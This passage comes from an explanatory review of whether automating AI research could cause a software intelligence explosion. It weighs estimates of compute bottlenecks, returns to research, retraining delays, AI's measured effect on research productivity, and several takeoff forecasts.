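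The history of the nanoGPT speedrun might also show how much of the work could have been done in parallel. A big enough team could have found most of the improvements simultaneously if they would have worked in any order, but it would have had to find them one at a time if each became useful only after the one before.

### Can more researchers make up for fixed computing power?

An AI company uses chips both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, but the researchers may then have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

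Limited computing power for experiments could hold back a very large workforce of AI researchers, depending on σ, which here measures how easily thinking can replace that computing power. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and progress accelerates under the usual condition that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power puts a ceiling on research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if research got easier as the technology advanced (a negative β). They find that implausible because even a fixed human staff would produce an explosion if β were negative.

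To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the companies responded when wages rose relative to the price of computing. A company that can easily replace people with computing will buy much more computing per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions won't change the ratio.

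The first version of the model has two inputs, staff and raw computing power. The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of computing, companies use about six times as much computing per employee. This suggests that the two inputs are good substitutes.

The second version replaces raw computing with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. This gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

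The two versions disagree because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if it was a good substitute for staff. But leading models grew so quickly that the cost of one experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on those experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace them with more staff.

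Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. They note that if the first were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, yet the result changes completely. The second has a worse data problem, because they had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same every year, so the estimate depends entirely on changes in staff numbers.

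The first estimate of σ, 2.58, is also sensitive to the data and method used. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating the price of computing differently lowers it to 0.89, which is below the threshold, though the paper describes the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar.

If σ is below 1, how high the ceiling is matters as much as whether there is one. Suppose computing accounts for two thirds of research spending and its amount stays fixed:

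| σ | Most that unlimited AI labour could multiply research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times |
| 0.95 | 2,200 times |

When σ is 0.9, the ceiling rules out endless acceleration but still allows a very large speed-up. Twenty-seven observations are too few to estimate σ precisely enough to choose between these rows. The data also come from a period when computing grew faster than staff, whereas automation would make researchers plentiful and computing scarce.

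### The threefold correction

Ho and Whitfill use the borderline value of σ = 1. Research effort is then proportional to compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3), so doubling the number of AI researchers while experiment compute stays fixed raises research effort by only 26%. The exponent of 1/3 on labour also divides r by three. Their estimate falls from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models. Progress would slow down in both cases, and would accelerate only if the uncorrected r were above 3.

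Ho and Whitfill derive the two-thirds exponent on computing from OpenAI's 2024 budget, because in a competitive market an input's share of spending should equal its exponent. OpenAI budgeted $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes computing 59% of the total. Computing's share rises to about 75% when the count includes only research staff but adds their equity and a broader range of research spending. Ho and Whitfill use the average of the two shares. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one unusual company in one year.

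The correction also assumes that better software doesn't reduce the computing that experiments need. But training a model to the level of GPT-2 takes 700 times less computing than it did in 2019, so the same chips can do 700 times as many of these training runs. If experiments of that size remained equally informative, experiment compute would in effect grow along with AI labour, and there would be no reason to divide r by three. If researchers need experiments near the size of the latest models, better software doesn't help in the same way, because companies also use it to improve the latest models.

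So a lot depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. Muon, the training method that cut the time in the GPT-2 contest, was first developed at that small scale. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot used it to train a model with a trillion parameters, but first had to fix an instability that the small experiments had missed because it became a problem only in larger models.

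However, learning from small experiments may not be enough to keep progress accelerating. Whitfill and Wu consider researchers who can predict the results of a full-size run from experiments a thousandth of the size. They can run a thousand times as many experiments, but this is a one-time gain and doesn't change the condition for an explosion. AIs would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones.

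They could also learn more from each chip-hour by choosing experiments better, designing them more carefully and stopping failing ones early. And they could work on things that need little computing, such as faster code for running a model, or better instructions and tools for an existing one. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and few spare chips would presumably shift toward such work. But that work would have diminishing returns too, and some of the ideas that matter most may need large runs.

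Ho and Whitfill want experiments to settle some of this. One would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how many useful algorithms they find. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They admit that only a few organizations have enough chips to run this second test on the largest models.

They would also measure how much software progress comes from better training data, since a large share might make an intelligence explosion less likely. Developers now improve data by paying human experts and having models practise on software that people wrote. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, neither method helps much once AI is better than the experts. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce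 data of superhuman quality. That argument is strongest for work that a computer can grade, such as mathematics and code.

The supply of chips may not stay fixed either. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector helps the others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. This result is a reply to the objection for the economy as a whole, but not for a software intelligence explosion, which happens without extra hardware.

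### How long does it take to train a successor?

A company can't use a better AI until it has built it. For a singularity, the time it takes to build each new generation of AI has to shrink towards zero, and Ord shows that it has to shrink quickly enough.

Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second takes half a year, the third takes a third of a year, and so on. A company would complete about 80 generations in five years and 12,000 in ten, but never infinitely many. In a toy model by Ray Solomonoff (1985), generations shorten faster. AI researchers design the chips they run on, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

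If infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, it would be enough for each generation to improve by the same amount as the last.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. Some self-improvement loops are short, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions in seconds, but they improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Better methods of pre-training take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

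For example, suppose each generation doubles software efficiency, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. With no minimum time per generation, efficiency would become infinite after 30 months. If each generation must take at least a month, efficiency would rise about 8,000-fold in those 30 months and about 4,000-fold a year after that.

Ord sketches an explosion in which growth speeds up while generations get shorter, settles at a fast but constant rate when they can't get any shorter, and levels off as AI approaches some other limit. If he is right, a model that fits the accelerating phase could make very inaccurate predictions soon after that phase ends.

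Training a new model from scratch is the most obvious reason for a minimum wait. A company can use better software to shorten this wait. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a 10-day run can produce a model as good as one that used to take 100 days. But the company then gives up the better model it could have trained in 100 days.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought research note from 2025, estimates the delay with a spreadsheet model:

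| Length of training runs at the start | Effect of retraining on the length of the explosion | Minimum length, except with very extreme inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | About 3 times as long | 10 months |
| 30 days | About 2 times as long | 7 months |

Forethought calls the note rough and isn't confident in its methods. A simpler calculation in the note gives a shorter delay, because it assumes that training runs are already very short when the explosion gets going. Retraining is therefore a stronger objection to an explosion that takes weeks than to one that takes a year or two.

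## How strong is the effect so far, and how fast could it become?

AI already speeds up AI research, but probably not enough yet for progress to keep accelerating without more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such acceleration would require each one-point gain on an index of AI capability to make research about 15% more productive. Since early 2025, each point has probably raised research productivity by at most 9%, though that figure seems to be rising. Forecasts of the pace after full automation vary widely, mainly because forecasters disagree about how large the initial speedup would be and how quickly progress would accelerate afterward.

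### Once around the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI progress as a diagram in which an arrow runs from each input to whatever it helps to produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, and the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. In the main loop, better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the software. If the product of these three elasticities is greater than 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers and chips.

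They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If doubling software efficiency helps as much as doubling training compute, the past relation between compute and scores implies a gain of about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues set r, the returns to research, at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by roughly 15%.

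Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code and scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point.

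At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the software raises research effort by about 48%. The extra effort then makes the software 48% more efficient instead of doubling it again, and the gain shrinks with each round. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

### How uncertain are the inputs?

Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The engineers' estimate was for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and it covers only engineering, which is one part of research. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that AI would perhaps double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies by early 2027.

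Cunningham and colleagues also give a formula that doesn't depend on surveys. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the gain in research effort per index point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by what a point is worth in extra copies. Older estimates imply a value of about 15% to 30% more copies per point. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 15% no share would be enough.

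The actual share is unknown, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, which is another reason to doubt the fourfold figure. However, the 15% to 30% range combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, so it may be badly out of date.

The value of r is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, and the threshold depends heavily on which one is right. The last column here keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year:

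| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | All AI software | 7% |
| 3.5 times | All AI software | 13% |
| 3 times | Pre-training (the value they use) | 15% |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training at the largest scale | 18% |
| 1.5 times | Pre-training at small scale | 42% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough, but the 2% to 4% from METR's survey would still be too low. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies run so many coding agents, which would raise the threshold.

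The elasticity of capability is the best measured of the three, but estimating it means assuming that better software and more training compute have the same effect on scores. The estimate also depends on what the index includes. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, while on Anthropic's version of the index it made about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks. A point on Anthropic's version may well be worth more to researchers.

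The 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain rose steadily from zero and averaged 9%, the latest point would be worth about 18%, which is above the threshold. With the twofold productivity gain at the top of METR's range, the latest point would be worth only about 9%. Chan and colleagues say newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite this same calculation, so this isn't independent evidence.

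The threshold applies to software alone. Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this strengthens the feedback loop. Progress could therefore accelerate before the software loop reaches the threshold by itself.

### What do the companies' own figures count?

AI companies have published several figures on how much of their research AI now does. Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues report these:

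| Measure | Change | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Share of research work that Claude "leads" | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
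| How often Claude beats human researchers at research decisions | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% for Mythos in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research compute that goes on running AI for coding | 100 times as large after six months, as of July 2026 | OpenAI |

Claude "leads" a piece of work if it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues give the starting figure as 1% and date it to March. If Claude did its 26% of the work without taking up anyone's time, and people did the rest no faster than before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could also be smaller, because people have to check what Claude does, and nobody may have bothered to do some of that work without it.

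Anthropic reports that it has not seen a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. A true fourfold increase in research effort would just double that pace if the parallel exponent (λ) were 0.5, and nearly triple it if λ were 0.75. So unless λ is very low, this finding also suggests that the engineers overestimated their gains.

OpenAI tests its models on debugging problems from its own research, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. A flat score is evidence that AI isn't taking over all of research as quickly as it took over coding. Research could still be getting faster, since agents can save people a lot of time without solving the hardest problems.

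### How can there be so much more code and so little more progress?

Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of a project writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI writes the same code eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.2 times as fast. The researcher could instead spend the same time on code and get eight times as much of it. But the researcher probably wrote the most useful code first, and much of the rest will be extra charts or small variations on experiments that were already unlikely to work.

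Even valuable code may improve only one part of a system. Cunningham and colleagues point out that once AI has made one step of training very cheap, the total cost depends on the steps it hasn't improved. Progress might therefore come in spurts that end when the parts that are easy to improve have been improved.

Progress could also speed up even as each improvement takes more work. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that the resources for research can grow faster than its difficulty. Developers made 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) on the hosting site GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. If a comparable improvement took three times as much work, but five times as much work got done, improvements would arrive about 1.7 times as often.

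Sunehag wouldn't count that as recursive self-improvement, because his definition requires each system to make comparable improvements more efficiently than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues use a weaker condition, which allows each improvement to take more work as long as research effort grows fast enough. So a hundredfold rise in the use of AI for coding is consistent with either an AI that has become much better at research or one that needs a lot of computing for each small gain.

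### How many years of progress could fit into one?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought starts after AI has taken over all of AI research. By then, a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. Chips stay fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check whether it is safe. The simulation draws four inputs at random:

- The initial speed-up of software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
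- r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The room left for improvement is between 6 and 16 years of progress at recent rates.
- The parallel exponent, after an adjustment for fixed experiment compute, is between 0.15 and 0.6, with a median of 0.3.

The results are in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress take six years' worth of software progress. The last column shows what their range for the initial speed-up would give if the pace then stayed constant:

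| Progress | Chance in the simulation | Chance at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the initial speed-up alone would give almost the same chances as the simulation. The feedback loop matters more for very short bursts. The one-year forecasts therefore depend more on the speed-up from replacing people with AI than on whether r is above or below 1.

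Davidson and Houlden estimate that speed-up in several ways. In their simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together, these changes make progress 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers implied a speed-up of between 10 and 28 times, depending on how interviewers asked the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median estimate of 8 times, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

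*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* forecasts the time from an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff to superintelligence. A superintelligence must do virtually every cognitive task better than the best humans, by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave these chances:

| Time from automated coding to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall view |
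|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland expects faster progress than the model predicts because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Companies with plenty of AI labour might also move to research that needs less computing power.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the average of existing estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. In their calculation, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the pace has risen more than tenfold after nine doublings, or 17 months.

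### Where the forecasts part ways

These central cases differ in how fast progress is at the start and how much it accelerates:

| Forecast | Software progress at the start | Length of each software doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Today's pace | 76% |
| Forethought, median inputs | 8 times today's pace | 97% at first |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, better research taste alone | Varies between simulations | 120% (for doublings of research speed, not of software) |

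The strong acceleration in the first row comes mostly from λ. Chan and colleagues average the estimates for three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40, although Ho and Whitfill, who produced those estimates, regard any value above 1 as unrealistic. If r stays the same and λ drops to 1, reaching a tenfold pace takes about two years instead of 17 months. It takes three years if λ is 0.6 and six if λ is 0.3.

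The calculation is also cautious in leaving out any initial jump when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate elsewhere in the paper that a leading company could run the equivalent of at least 2 million researchers. They divide the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the number of tokens an AI uses for a day of research work. Today's leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so this would be roughly a thousandfold increase. At a λ of 1.40, progress would immediately become almost 16,000 times as fast, which is implausible. A lower λ and a moderate initial jump would be more plausible, and would bring the calculation closer to Forethought's.

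Forethought's weaker acceleration depends on its median r of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it in the same kinds of ways as Eth and Davidson. One adjustment doubles r because better training also makes AI more capable. Without that doubling, r would be below 1 and progress in the central case would slow down from the start.

Even if r starts at 1.2, progress doesn't speed up for long. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, so it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, after a gain of about two orders of magnitude. Progress continues long after that, but at a falling rate. Davidson and Houlden contrast their forecast with the view of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. In the central case, the two views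 differ less than they seem to about how long progress would keep speeding up.

The AI Futures forecast depends more on how quickly AI's research taste improves. The same forecasters expected a faster takeoff in their scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), and they attribute most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves. They also start measuring earlier than Forethought does, when AI can do the coding but people may still have better research taste. If taste lags far behind coding, much of Lifland's one or three years could pass before full automation. Growth in computing power, which their model includes and Forethought's does not, shortens their forecast.

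The time needed also depends on which end point is being forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* converts progress in AI research into general ability very roughly. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI can't become good at most things without practice, and that the necessary data doesn't exist for most tasks. It also argues that simulations wouldn't solve this, partly because AI researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand. If that is right, Forethought's years of progress could happen quickly in programming and mathematics, while superintelligence in Lifland's sense could take much longer.

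All these chances assume that AI has already taken over the research, and they would be lower if they included the wait for that to happen. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 8%. Those figures include the chance that AI won't have taken over the research by then. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. Multiplying that by Forethought's 60% chance of three years of progress in one gives about 36%, so much of the gap between the experts' 20% and Forethought's 60% could come from disagreement about when full automation will arrive.
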